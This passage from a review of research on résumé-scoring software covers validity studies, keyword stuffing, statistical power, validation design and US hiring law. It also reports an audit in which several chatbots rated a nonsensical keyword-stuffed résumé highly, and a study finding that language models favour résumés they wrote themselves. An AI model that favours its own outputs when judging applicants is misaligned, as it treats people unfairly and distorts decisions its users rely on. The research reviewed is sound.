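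The correction term's coefficient also, oddly, changes sign depending on the performance measure. It is 0.23 for value-added, which implies that people hired despite a low predicted chance had unrecorded strengths, but −0.10 for expert observations and −0.11 for student evaluations, which implies that they had unrecorded weaknesses. Teachers who are good at raising test scores may really be less impressive to watch, and value-added scores were available for fewer teachers, but the correction may also be picking up noise.

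To test whether the predictions would be useful in practice, the researchers divided hired teachers in test samples into those the model would have recommended and those it wouldn't. When the model selected teachers on predicted value-added, the recommended teachers' value-added was 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others'. Their expert observations were 0.27 standard deviations better, their student evaluations were 0.08 standard deviations better, and they stayed about half a year longer.

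Assuming predictions and performance follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.22 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 if the model recommended half the teachers, or 0.11 if it recommended a tenth. Both are weak, but not much weaker than the recent average uncorrected correlation of 0.16 for ability tests.

The slides give a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.25 for the difference, based on 200 repetitions of the test. This interval is too narrow. If the repetitions divided the same teachers in different ways, they don't show how much the result would vary with different teachers. With 866 teachers, half of them recommended, sampling error alone would give an interval of about 0.09 to 0.35.

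The slides also value the improvement at at least $44,000 a year per teacher in students' future earnings. However, they cite a range of $150,000 to $400,000 for one standard deviation of value-added, and 0.22 times the lower figure is only $33,000. Even that would be a large return on cheap software, if the estimate holds for future hires.

According to the 2018 abstract, candidates the model would have recommended "outperformed the actual candidates" the district chose. The slides compare some hired teachers with others, because nobody saw the rejected applicants teach in the district. The comparison therefore can't show that the model found better people among the rejected applicants.

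The gain also depends on which outcome the employer selects for. When the model selected people by how long they were likely to stay, the recommended teachers stayed three and a half years longer than the rest. Their value-added was 0.14 standard deviations higher, but their scores from expert observations were 0.13 lower and their student evaluations 0.08 lower. An employer that trains a model to reduce turnover may therefore hire somewhat worse staff by some other measures.

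### Counting categories in Air Force applications

In *Using Natural Language Processing to Increase Prediction and Reduce Subgroup Differences*, Campion, Campion and colleagues studied 1,828 applications to the Air Force's Officer Training School in 2019. They came from about 1,450 people, because 378 applied for both flying and non-flying jobs. Six of the eight researchers worked for the Air Force, which wanted to know whether it could use natural language processing software in hiring.

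IBM software extracted words and phrases from 15 parts of the application, including past jobs, duties, achievements, a statement of objectives and letters of reference. It then grouped them into categories, using shared words, word roots, a built-in dictionary and how often phrases occurred close together. For example, "shift lead" and "team leadership" both went into a leadership category. The researchers dropped any category that fewer than 1% of applicants mentioned. For descriptions of past duties, this left more than 660 categories for each type of job.

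An applicant's score for each part of the application was the number of different categories it mentioned. Campion and colleagues describe the grouping as similar in concept to LDA, but unlike the shares in an LDA mixture, the counts don't have to add up to a fixed total. Someone who mentions ten kinds of duty therefore gets a higher score than someone who describes a single duty at length. The scores also involve no comparison with a job posting. They are closer to a keyword match score with several hundred equally weighted terms.

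The researchers found that counting every mention of a category made prediction worse than counting each category once. They suggest that extra mentions may reflect repetition rather than more skill or experience. TF-IDF and LDA scores also increase when an applicant repeats the right words, which is a reason to be wary of them, although nobody tested either method on these applications. Length doesn't seem to explain the results, because adjusting for word count made hardly any difference.

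Training results were available for 300 people in flying jobs and 622 in non-flying jobs. The researchers first predicted these results from ability tests, college grades and the number of past jobs, then added the text scores. The table shows the percentage of the variation in training results that each model explained.

| Training result | Job type | Without text | With text | With text, cross-validated |
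|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and exercises | Flying | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Tests and exercises | Non-flying | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Instructor's ranking | Flying | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Instructor's ranking | Non-flying | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Other trainees' ranking | Flying | 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Other trainees' ranking | Non-flying | 7 | 13 | 9 |

The text scores added between 3 and 8 percentage points, an average of 5.3. But these figures come from a formula that adjusts for the number of predictors, and the models did worse in cross-validation. In non-flying jobs, the cross-validated model with text explained 12% of the variation in tests and exercises, less than the adjusted 13% for the model without text. This comparison slightly favors the model without text, which would probably also do worse in cross-validation. Still, the text may add less than 5 points when the Air Force scores new applicants.

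### Did the words matter, or the applicant's background?

Descriptions of past duties are the part of the application most like a résumé. The number of different duties that applicants mentioned had correlations of 0.11 to 0.23 with the training results, roughly as high as the raw correlations for ability tests. At first sight, this is encouraging for scoring résumés by theme.

However, some applicants were already enlisted in the Air Force and others were civilians, and the two groups filled in their applications quite differently. For applicants to non-flying jobs, the table shows the average number of categories each group mentioned. The last column shows how strongly the number of categories correlated with instructors' rankings among those who went through training.

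| Part of the application | With Air Force experience | Without it | Correlation with instructor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in all jobs | 31.5 | 18.4 | 0.21 |
| Career achievements | 6.9 | 3.8 | 0.24 |
| Statement of objectives | 45.5 | 31.4 | 0.26 |
| Interviewer's comments | 26.6 | 9.0 | 0.25 |
| Personal achievements | 5.6 | 7.8 | 0.01 |
| Letters of reference | 34.1 | 69.0 | −0.14 |

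A higher category count went with a better ranking where Air Force applicants mentioned more categories than civilians, but with a worse ranking in letters of reference, where civilians' letters contained twice as many. We would expect this pattern if people who had already served in the Air Force did better in its training school and the counts partly reflected who had served. It is hard to see why more varied praise in a reference letter would otherwise predict worse performance.

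The main analyses combine the two groups without adjusting for Air Force experience. Some of the text scores' contribution may therefore come from reflecting that experience, which the Air Force could have identified from the application form. The scores still have some value, but they are weaker evidence that the range of themes in someone's work history predicts performance.

The text also included material that no résumé contains, and much of the predictive power came from that material. In the models with all the predictors, the interviewer's comments and the statement of objectives had some of the largest weights. The weights for past duties were close to zero in non-flying jobs, and reached 0.13 for only two of the three results in flying jobs. Without the interviewer's comments, the text still improved on predictions based on the selection board's ratings, but the average improvement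 fell from 8.0 to 6.7 percentage points for flying jobs and from 5.0 to 4.3 for non-flying jobs.

Counting categories added useful information to the ratings of the board's three senior officers, even though they had read the same text. Even trained assessors apparently miss some of the useful information in an application.

### What does training leave out?

Campion and colleagues treat training as a new officer's first job, which is partly reasonable. The course lasts 9 to 17 weeks. Trainees take written tests, give briefings and lead field exercises. The school also grades their fitness, their dress and the state of their dormitories. All trainees take the same course, so their results are easier to compare than performance ratings from different units.

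But an officer who does well in training may still be a poor pilot or manager. The results don't show how officers cope with a long posting, whether their units perform well or how long they stay. Doing well in training also depends on learning quickly, which may matter less once someone knows the job. In the meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues, past experience predicted training results better than job performance, and the same could be true of a score based on past experience.

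### Predicting personality from CVs

In *Machine learning in recruiting*, Grunenberg, Peters and colleagues (2024) used LDA on real CVs. Their data came from 8,313 applicants to an Australian recruitment platform that finds part-time jobs for students. Most applicants had uploaded a CV, averaging about 560 words. They had also written a short answer about something they would like to learn and completed a 20-question personality test.

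The researchers turned each text into 694 numbers. LDA supplied 100, one for each topic. Another 200 summarised which words and phrases appeared, 300 came from word embeddings, and 93 came from the program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, which Weaver also used. The last was the length of the text. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then estimated the applicant's scores on five personality traits.

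On average, the predictions correlated 0.25 with the applicants' own answers to the personality test. Grunenberg and colleagues say recruiters did worse in earlier research. The test had only four questions per trait, so some of the disagreement may be due to the test. But the models used all 694 numbers together, so we can't tell how much the LDA topics contributed.

The study also did not measure job performance, so it can't show how well its predictions correlate with it. If a trait correlates 0.20 with performance, a prediction that correlates 0.25 with the trait would correlate only 0.05 with performance, unless the text also contained other clues about how well people work.

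Grunenberg and colleagues also tested the predictions against the kinds of work that 3,469 applicants said interested them, such as accounting, marketing or programming. They report that the predictions did as well as the personality test, and sometimes better. But a CV that lists several accounting courses would suggest an interest in accounting even if it revealed nothing about personality. An interest in accounting also doesn't show that an applicant would be good at it.

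### How much of the case for machine learning comes from résumés?

In the 2025 review discussed earlier, Campion concludes that machine-learned scores predict job performance "as well as or better than existing hiring procedures". This is the strongest claim for such scores by a specialist in personnel selection. Campion also co-wrote the 2016 essay study and the Air Force study, so the review partly assesses Campion's own work.

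Campion claims that machine-learned scores predict supervisors' ratings of job performance, but most of the evidence doesn't come from résumés. Campion cites studies of assessments for managers and technical professionals, and Liff and colleagues' study of video interviews with call centre and maintenance workers. Another study used assessments to predict turnover and job performance among warehouse workers. For applications, the review's summary of the evidence lists the Minneapolis study and the essay study, which predicted assessors' ratings. The summary separately cites the Air Force study as evidence that scoring past experience can improve the prediction of job performance, although that study measured training results.

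*Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) combines six projects. Many of the researchers worked for Amazon or for Modern Hire and DDI, which sell hiring assessments. In one project, a computer scored answers to assessment exercises at least as reliably and validly as human judges. In another, adding computer-scored answers to an existing set of tests slightly improved the tests' validity.

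These results are promising for assessments, but résumés differ from assessment answers. In an assessment, every applicant for the support job might read about the same angry customer and explain what they would do. The employer chose that situation because it resembles the work, so differences between the answers are likely to be relevant. On a résumé, applicants choose what to mention. An applicant who dealt with angry customers every day may leave them out because she thought her software skills would look better.

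In one project, Koenig and colleagues used 7,017 answers from applicants to more than 50 organisations to test whether an algorithm trained on some questions could score answers to others. It could, especially in certain conditions, but the researchers compared its scores with experts' ratings of the answers, not with job performance. Researchers have to check whether an algorithm still works even when only the question changes, so employers shouldn't assume that results for assessment answers carry over to résumés.

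The Minneapolis and Air Force studies are the main remaining evidence for scoring written applications. They support only the claim that software can find some useful information in a detailed application form. Neither tested a score for how closely the topics of an ordinary résumé match a job posting.

### Similarity or prediction?

A topic-model score can measure similarity or predict performance, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. Measuring similarity, as in Schiller's search, is an unsupervised method, meaning the software isn't given examples of the right answer. A supervised method learns from examples, such as the performance of people the employer has already hired.

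Suppose a company is hiring support agents and has a topic model with three topics, for helpdesk, shop and warehouse work. The job posting is entirely about helpdesk work. One applicant's résumé is 80% helpdesk, 10% shop and 10% warehouse, and another's is 40% helpdesk, 50% shop and 10% warehouse. The first résumé is more similar to the posting, so it ranks higher.

Now suppose the company also knows how many requests its current agents resolve per day, and uses regression to find out how their topics relate to their work:

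predicted requests = 14 + 2 × helpdesk share + 5 × shop share

The three shares always add up to 1, so the warehouse topic needs no weight of its own, and the other weights measure the difference from a résumé that is entirely about warehouses. The formula predicts 14 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 16.1 requests for the first applicant and 14 + 0.8 + 2.5 = 17.3 for the second. The second applicant now ranks higher because, in this made-up company, people who have worked in shops are better with customers. A similarity score can't reflect this, however good the topic model is, because it always ranks applicants by how closely their résumés resemble the posting.

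The Minneapolis study contains both kinds of score. The relevance measure is a similarity score, because the researchers calculated the distance from teaching without using any data on how well people taught. Its coefficients of 0.11, 0.05 and −0.04 are therefore the best available guide to how well similarity alone predicts performance. The difference of 0.22 standard deviations between recommended and other teachers came from a model that learned how to weight relevance, reasons for leaving and the other predictors, so a company that sells similarity scores can't fairly cite it.

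The supervised model in the 2016 essay study learned from assessors' ratings, and the one in Cowgill's experiment learned from job offers, so neither learned from job performance.

Topic models have one advantage for supervised scoring. They turn thousands of words into a few dozen numbers, which reduces the risk of overfitting. Schiller's 42 topics amount to 41 separate predictors, since the shares add up to 1. If all of them were useless, a regression on 300 workers would still seem to explain 41 ÷ 299, or 14%, of the variation in performance, compared with 33% for the 100 useless words in the earlier example. That 14% corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 between predicted and actual performance, all of it due to chance.

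An employer with only a few hundred hires may therefore gain nothing by learning a separate weight for each theme. Campion and colleagues faced this problem with the Air Force applications, which contained hundreds of categories. In cross-validation, weights learned by regression predicted the selection board's ratings no better than simple counts of the categories did, and sometimes worse.

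## What happens when applicants write for the software?

Applicants can raise a keyword match score in minutes by copying terms from the posting, which doesn't make them better at the job. A score that predicted performance before applicants knew about it can therefore stop doing so once they learn how it works.

Suppose four people apply for the support job, and the score is again the percentage of the posting's 20 required terms that appear in the résumé. At first, nobody thinks about the software, and people with more relevant experience tend to use more of the terms.

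| Applicant | Requests resolved per day | Score at first | Score if only D copies the terms | Score if everyone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| B | 15 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| C | 17 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| D | 13 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The first set of scores has a correlation of 0.80 with performance, far higher than any real résumé score would have. If all four applicants copy the terms, they all score 100, and choosing by score is no better than choosing at random. If only D, the weakest applicant, copies them, D ranks first and the correlation is −0.40, which leaves the employer worse off than if everyone had copied them.

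Pasting the whole posting into a résumé also raises its TF-IDF similarity to the posting and moves its topic mixture towards the one wanted for the job. Padding may partly explain why the insurance agents with the longest skill lists were the least likely to produce.

### Keyword stuffing

A language model could in principle detect when a résumé uses relevant terms incorrectly. *Fairness Is Not Enough* tested this on 13 chatbot versions from eight companies, all available for free in mid-2025. The author had no outside funding but later became a contractor for Microsoft, which owns one of the chatbots.

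The test used two made-up résumés from service workers applying for a finance director job. Neither applicant had any relevant experience. One résumé was well written, and the other was full of finance terms used absurdly. For example, it mentioned overhearing conversations about working capital. Each of the 13 chatbots rated each résumé three times, in separate chats, on a scale of 1 to 100. The table shows the average ratings from six of them.

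| Model | Résumé without finance terms | Résumé with finance terms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Copilot (Quick Response) | 25 | 45 |
| Magistral (from Mistral) | 10 | 89.5 |
| Grok 3 | 15 | 92 |

With the other seven, the stuffed résumé scored between 5 and 20 points higher. GPT-4o described it as satirical or incoherent.

Grok 3 was also bad at telling relevant from irrelevant experience when nobody was trying to fool it. For a job as a human resources manager, it gave 92 to both an HR manager and a bank's call centre manager, and 89 to a finance manager. GPT-4o gave the same three people 83, 61 and 24. Grok's 92 for the stuffed résumé may therefore have been roughly what it gave any résumé that looked like an office worker's.

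Two résumés are a very small sample, and they differed in more than their finance terms, so the keywords may not account for the whole difference. The audit also included no chatbot versions released after mid-2025, so its ratings don't describe current ones.

But the stuffed résumé was an easy test. A more careful cheat would write "managed working capital of $40 million", and no software can tell from that sentence alone whether it is true. The test by Castleman and colleagues couldn't detect this weakness either, because it treated every qualification on a résumé as real. Better language models will probably catch more nonsense, but they would need information from outside the résumé to catch a plausible lie.

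### Models that favour their own writing

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers may use them to read those résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether models prefer résumés they wrote themselves to equivalent ones written by people or by other models. The experiment used 2,245 human-written résumés from before generative AI was common. The paper reports evidence that this preference can distort how models evaluate applicants. The study measured the models' evaluations, not hiring decisions or job performance.

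Such a preference could be very unfair to individuals without changing a score's validity much, so an employer that looked only at the validity coefficient would hardly notice it. Suppose half the applicants use the same model as the employer, which raises their scores by one standard deviation, and that choice of model is unrelated to skill. A correlation of 0.20 between score and performance would fall only to 0.18. But if the pass mark is one standard deviation above the original average, 50% of the applicants who used the favoured model would pass, compared with 16% of the others.

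### Tailored cover letters before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on how easily produced text affects real hiring comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online jobs. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal, similar to a cover letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. Princeton University funded the work, and Freelancer.com provided the data.

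After the hiring was over, the researchers had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether they showed that the applicant had read and understood the posting. The website ranked applicants mostly by their reputation on the site and ignored the content of proposals. So unlike the scores in an applicant tracking system, these scores couldn't have influenced which applications employers saw first.

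Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26, when the average price was $149. Among 8,185 people who were hired, each extra point on the tailoring scale was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of completing the job with a five-star rating. The correlation was only about 0.11, but few studies have linked the fit between an application and a posting to anything so close to job performance.

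By the spring of 2024, the average tailoring score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5. Proposals written with the website's AI tool, launched in April 2023, averaged 11.9. Employers now valued an extra standard deviation of tailoring at about $15. Among the 1,659 people who got the work, tailoring was no longer related to whether they completed it with a five-star rating. The smaller sample can't explain the change, because the margin of error was only about half a percentage point per point of tailoring.

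In the example of the four applicants, the score became useless because everyone had the same one. On Freelancer.com, tailoring scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer predicted how well people would work. An employer therefore can't tell whether a score still predicts performance by checking whether it separates applicants.

The comparison is limited because freelancers could also use ChatGPT to write the code, which may have changed who could finish a job, and because the website recorded results only for freelancers who were hired. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals carry no information, and found that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, because it infers ability from workers' asking prices and the time they spent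 applying.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) tests keyword scoring more directly, because it measures tailoring by the TF-IDF cosine similarity between the letter and the posting. It uses 5.8 million applications to 114,244 web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same website, from January to September 2023. The Cowles Foundation at Yale University funded the study. Freelancer.com checked the draft for confidential data but had no say in the findings.

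Using the AI tool made a letter about 1.3 standard deviations more similar to the posting. The increase was largest for applicants who had written the most generic letters. Before the tool was introduced, applicants with more similar letters got more callbacks (private conversations with the employer) and more job offers. Afterwards, the relation between similarity and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the relation between similarity and offers disappeared.

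The relation between tailoring and callbacks also fell by 36% for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so they seem to have discounted tailored letters in general, including those people wrote themselves. The fall was larger among employers who had hired on the site before.

Even before the tool was introduced, similarity explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks once Cui and colleagues had accounted for price, reputation and other factors. They had no ratings of individual workers' performance, but the share of jobs completed successfully didn't change after it was introduced. One possible reason is that employers gave about 22% more weight to reputation when choosing whom to contact. Most employers outside such websites have no comparable record of an applicant's past work.

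These results make older evidence on written applications harder to rely on. The Minneapolis, Air Force and essay studies all used applications written before ChatGPT existed. Campion warns that AI-generated text could affect everything applicants write from now on, and says most questions about it are still unanswered.

### Does tailoring show effort?

A defender of match scores could argue that even easy tailoring is useful, because it shows that the applicant read the posting and wanted the job. Economists call this a signal. It works if tailoring is easier or more worthwhile for good applicants than for bad ones.

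Galdin and Silbert could test this because the website recorded how long each person took between opening a posting and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. The same person wrote more tailored proposals when taking longer. Among people who got the work, those who had spent twice as long applying were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Accounting for time spent reduced the relation between tailoring and five-star completion by 41%, so a good part of that relation was due to effort.

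After ChatGPT's release, time spent on a proposal still predicted five-star completion about as well as before, but tailoring no longer reliably indicated time spent. Among proposals written with the AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored. The defender's argument was therefore correct for this website in 2021 but no longer correct by 2024.

The website could instead rank applicants by time spent on the page, but once they found out, they would leave it open while they did something else.

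Effort may still affect who gets hired. Cui and colleagues found that people submitted more than three quarters of AI-written letters within a minute of generating them. When the same person spent about three minutes longer on an application, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher; the average chance was 0.44%. The researchers warn that the extra time may not have caused the increase. For example, people may spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them.

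### Can better writing help employers find good people?

Applicants can get help with their writing without misleading employers. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment from the summer of 2021 that compared two explanations of why employers prefer well-written résumés. In the "signaling view", good writing is a sign of ability, so helping everyone write well hides who is able. In the "clarity view", good writing makes it easier to see what an applicant can do, so help benefits employers too.

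The researchers randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers on a large online labour market a tool that pointed out mistakes in spelling, grammar and style. They analysed the 194,700 who completed a résumé and whose profiles the website approved. Within a month, 3.1% of those without the tool and 3.3% of those with it had found work, a relative increase of 8%, with a margin of error from 3% to 13%. People with the tool didn't apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so the difference probably came from how employers reacted to their résumés.

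Employers' private ratings averaged 8.84 out of 10 in both groups, based on 4,433 ratings. If the tool had misled employers into hiring worse workers, the ratings should have been lower in the group that had it. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the clarity view.

The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because only about one in 14 of the people who found work with the tool owed the job to it. If these extra workers were 0.2 standard deviations worse than the rest, the group's average rating would have fallen by only about 0.03 points, less than half the standard error. The researchers would usually have missed a difference that small, though the paper puts the chance of detecting it at 80%. The result does make it unlikely that the extra workers were a full standard deviation worse.

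The tool also corrected only language. It didn't match résumés to postings or suggest skills to add, so the experiment can't show that tailoring is harmless. The researchers expected more powerful writing tools to destroy any value writing had as a signal.

The clarity view applies to some tailoring. Ana, who lost points for writing "client" instead of "customer", could have made her score more accurate by changing the word. The same could be true of applicant C, who resolves 17 requests a day but scored only 40. If C has done the work but described it in other words, an honest rewrite might raise the score to 80. That would raise the correlation between score and performance from 0.80 to 0.91, if no other applicant changed anything.

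So careers advisers can reasonably tell people to use the posting's terms for things they have really done. But D gets the same credit from the software for the same words. Rewriting could therefore make scores more or less accurate, depending on how many applicants are like C and how many are like D, and none of these studies counted them.

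## What would a sound validation study require?

To find out whether a résumé score predicts performance, an employer has to record the score before hiring, hide it from everyone who could act on it, and later compare it with how well the people it hired do the job. No study discussed so far did all of this for a score that matches résumés with a posting. Suppose a company hires about 400 customer support agents a year and wants to test its résumé-scoring software.

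### From job analysis to follow-up

The company starts with a job analysis. Someone watches agents at work, then asks experienced agents and supervisors how often each task comes up and how much it matters. The company might learn that agents mostly handle billing complaints, that a third of callers speak only Spanish, and that new agents learn Zendesk within a week. These findings help it decide which terms belong in the posting and what counts as good work.

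The company then chooses its criterion and writes it down before anyone sees results. It might count the requests each agent resolves per day from the fourth month to the twelfth, leaving out those that customers reopen. Agents who quit before the fourth month have no output to count, and ignoring them would make a score that favours people who soon leave look better than it is. The company should therefore record early departures as a second criterion.

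When an application arrives, the software scores it, and the company stores the score, the résumé, the posting and the software version. It keeps the scores of rejected applicants too, because it will need them to correct for range restriction. If a language model produces the score, the company should score each résumé several times to see how much the result varies. But the main analysis should use a single run if that is what recruiters would normally see.

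Recruiters and managers must not see the scores during the study. If an employer with 2,000 applications a day can't do without its software for a year, it could read a random sample of applications instead, which would also bring some low scorers into the study.

A year after the last hire, the company compares scores with performance. If the score uses a fixed list of keywords, the company can test it on every hire. If the company learned the weights from performance data, it has to test them on other hires, preferably later ones, and look at those results only once.

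The study should also compare the score with something simpler, such as asking applicants whether they have worked in customer support before. If their answers predict performance equally well, the company doesn't need the software for this purpose.

The study takes about two years, and the vendor may have changed the software by then. The company can rescore the saved résumés with the new version, but close agreement between versions doesn't guarantee similar validity, for the same reason that agreement with recruiters doesn't. Rewriting the job posting also changes match scores. Applicants can change how they write too, as they did on Freelancer.com after ChatGPT came out, so the company should repeat the study occasionally even if it has changed nothing itself.

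### Following applicants or testing current staff

A concurrent study is much quicker. The company asks its current agents for their résumés, scores them and compares the scores with their recent performance. This design has a serious flaw for résumés because an agent who learned Zendesk at the company will now list it, so the score partly measures what the job taught her. Current staff also have little reason to tailor their résumés to the posting, and many poor performers have already left.

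Fine found similar results for employees and applicants, but this may not hold for résumé scores, because getting a job probably changes someone's résumé more than it changes their test answers.

A better shortcut is to score the résumés that past hires submitted when they applied, including those of people who have since left. The score can't have influenced their managers, because it didn't exist at the time. Shafiq's insurance study used roughly this design, but changes in the mix of recruits made its results hard to interpret. Résumés from before ChatGPT may also be a poor guide to today's applicants. This design is useful for deciding whether to test a score in a full study of new applicants.

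### How many hires are enough?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant correlation if a correlation of a given size really exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The number of hires they need is about:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))]² + 3

| Correlation among hires | Hires needed | Years for a company that hires 20 a year |
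|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,134 | 157 |
| 0.10 | 782 | 39 |
| 0.20 | 194 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 85 | 4 |

The company with 400 new agents a year could detect a correlation of 0.10 after two years of hiring, but its estimate would still be rough. If the observed correlation were 0.10 among 782 hires, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.03 to 0.17.

The table uses the correlation among hires. In the earlier example, where a company hired the top fifth by score and relied on supervisors' ratings, this correlation was 0.077, compared with 0.20 among applicants. Detecting a correlation of 0.077 takes about 1,320 hires, nearly seven times as many as detecting 0.20. Hiding the score and measuring performance more reliably can therefore shorten data collection by years.

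Showing that a score improves on existing information can take even more hires. In the earlier example, interview ratings correlate 0.30 with performance and a résumé score correlates 0.20. Detecting what the score adds takes about 180 hires if the ratings and the score are uncorrelated, and about 2,100 if they correlate 0.50 with each other.

A small employer can't learn much from its own records. With 50 hires and a true correlation of 0.10 between score and performance, it has about an 11% chance of a significant result. The observed correlation would have to be at least 0.28 to be significant, so a significant positive result would overstate the true correlation nearly threefold or more. An insignificant result wouldn't show that the score is useless either, because an observed correlation of 0.20 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.45.

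Small employers can pool their data, which the Uniform Guidelines encourage. Ten companies with 80 similar hires each would have 800 between them. Calculating the correlation within each company and then averaging the results keeps differences between companies from being mistaken for an effect of the score. Large vendors are well placed to organise this. Workday, for example, told a court in November 2026 that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

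### Can an employer defend a score by its content?

An employer can sometimes justify a requirement without performance data by showing content validity. The Guidelines define this as evidence that the content of a selection method "is representative of important aspects of performance on the job". A simulated call with an angry customer is a clear example, because the applicant does part of the work. A résumé only reports that the applicant has done such work or has a skill it requires.

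A keyword can qualify if a job analysis shows that employees need the skill from their first day. The Guidelines don't accept content validity for skills that people will learn on the job. At the support company, Spanish could therefore qualify, but Zendesk could not. "Leadership" would fail because the Guidelines also exclude such broad traits.

The employer then has to show that the word is good evidence of the skill. It could phone 50 applicants whose résumés mention Spanish and 50 whose résumés don't, and talk to them in Spanish. Suppose 45 of the first group can hold a conversation, but so can 15 of the second. The keyword is then fairly reliable evidence that an applicant speaks Spanish, but its absence doesn't reliably show that they can't, so a filter requiring it would reject many Spanish speakers.

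Content validity is a weaker defence for a ranking. The Guidelines allow an employer to rank people on this basis only if it can show that a higher score is likely to mean better performance. A job analysis alone isn't enough. Liu and colleagues drew their terms and weights from a job analysis, and the scores still barely predicted performance.

Topics are harder to defend than keywords because someone must interpret a topic before it can be linked to a job requirement. Campion notes that linking a score to the knowledge and skills needed for a job "requires knowing what the ML is measuring", but thinks machine learning can often meet this condition because even opaque methods produce descriptions of the features they score. For a topic model, that description is a list of words, and Campion and Campion (2025) point out in *A review of text analysis in human resource management research*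 that people still have to decide what the list means.

Calling a topic "billing experience" isn't enough, because the Guidelines reject claims of validity that rest on a method's name. The company could show several experts the topic's leading words and the résumés with the highest and lowest shares of it, without revealing the proposed label. If the experts independently say the topic is about billing, and the job analysis shows that billing matters, the company can reasonably claim that the topic detects billing experience. It still can't claim that a résumé with twice the share comes from a better agent. If the company refits the model, it has to check the topics again.

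A study of later job performance could show that an unlabelled topic predicts it, but the employer wouldn't know why. For example, a topic full of old software names might reflect useful experience, or it might mainly reflect the applicant's age.

### What one vendor offers as evidence

Moore's *Science-based matching*, published by Hirevue, a company that sells interviewing and assessment software, gives an unusually detailed account of a matching method. The method is used by a chatbot that recommends jobs to visitors on employers' careers pages. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracts the knowledge, skills and abilities in a person's background and in each job description. A second, Claude Haiku 4.5, rates how well each of the three matches on a five-point scale. The software averages the ratings, then adjusts the result for level of experience and location. For example, ratings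 of 5, 4 and 3 average 4, and a made-up experience weight of 0.8 would lower that to 3.2.

The evidence is a test on 200 synthetic candidates and 15 jobs. The system's ratings correlated 0.79 with what Moore calls "expert-calibrated ground truth". Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.63. Ignoring ties, this means the system and the reference ratings put about 82% of pairs in the same order.

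This is agreement with labels. Moore fairly calls it preliminary and says that validation on real data will follow. The paper reports no data on who was hired or how well anyone worked. It cites research in which the fit between people and their jobs was meaningfully related to performance, but that research didn't test Hirevue's ratings. Applying it to them assumes that they measure the same kind of fit.

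The paper also describes analyzing job descriptions as a form of automated job analysis. That is too generous, because the software processes only what the employer wrote. Many descriptions are out of date, and the resulting profiles will be too.

Hirevue's system needs less evidence than a screening tool would, because it doesn't reject anyone or show its ratings to employers. Someone who gets a poor recommendation can still apply for another job. An employer that wanted to use the same ratings to rank applicants would need its own validation study, and a new check whenever Hirevue changed language models.

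### When does US law ask for validation?

Campion considers the Uniform Guidelines and SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* the two main authorities on employee selection. Both require selection methods to be related to the job and to give reliable scores. The *Principles* offer professional advice for any selection method. They recommend performance measures that are relevant, reliable and free from outside influences, such as a supervisor's knowledge of an employee's selection score.

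The Guidelines require validation only when a method has an adverse impact, meaning that it passes people of one race, sex or ethnic group much less often than those of another. As a rule of thumb, agencies infer adverse impact when a group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If a résumé score passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.6, and the employer has to justify the score or stop using it this way.

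For a study of later performance, the Guidelines normally call for a correlation significant at the 5% level and evidence that the method is useful, because significance alone doesn't establish usefulness. The employer has to describe its performance measures in full and report the averages, the spread of scores and any corrections for range restriction or unreliability. This kind of study has 34 essential items of documentation, and a content validity study has 19.

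Those counts come from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which cites them as a reason to abandon the requirements. Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, requires a practice with an adverse impact to be "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The office, which gives legal advice to the US government, argues that an employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. It also argues that nearly every hiring practice has an adverse impact on some group, so a strict validation requirement pushes employers to make decisions by race.

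Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that under civil rights law, any screening device, including a machine that scores résumés, is judged by whether it measures what the job requires.

The disagreement matters for résumé scores because many requirements sound sensible but don't predict performance. An insurer could call a demand for insurance experience rational, although Shafiq's data didn't support one. The office has a point about the burden on small employers, most of which could never hire enough people for a conclusive study. That burden is a reason to accept pooled studies, but a plausible requirement still needs evidence that it predicts performance.

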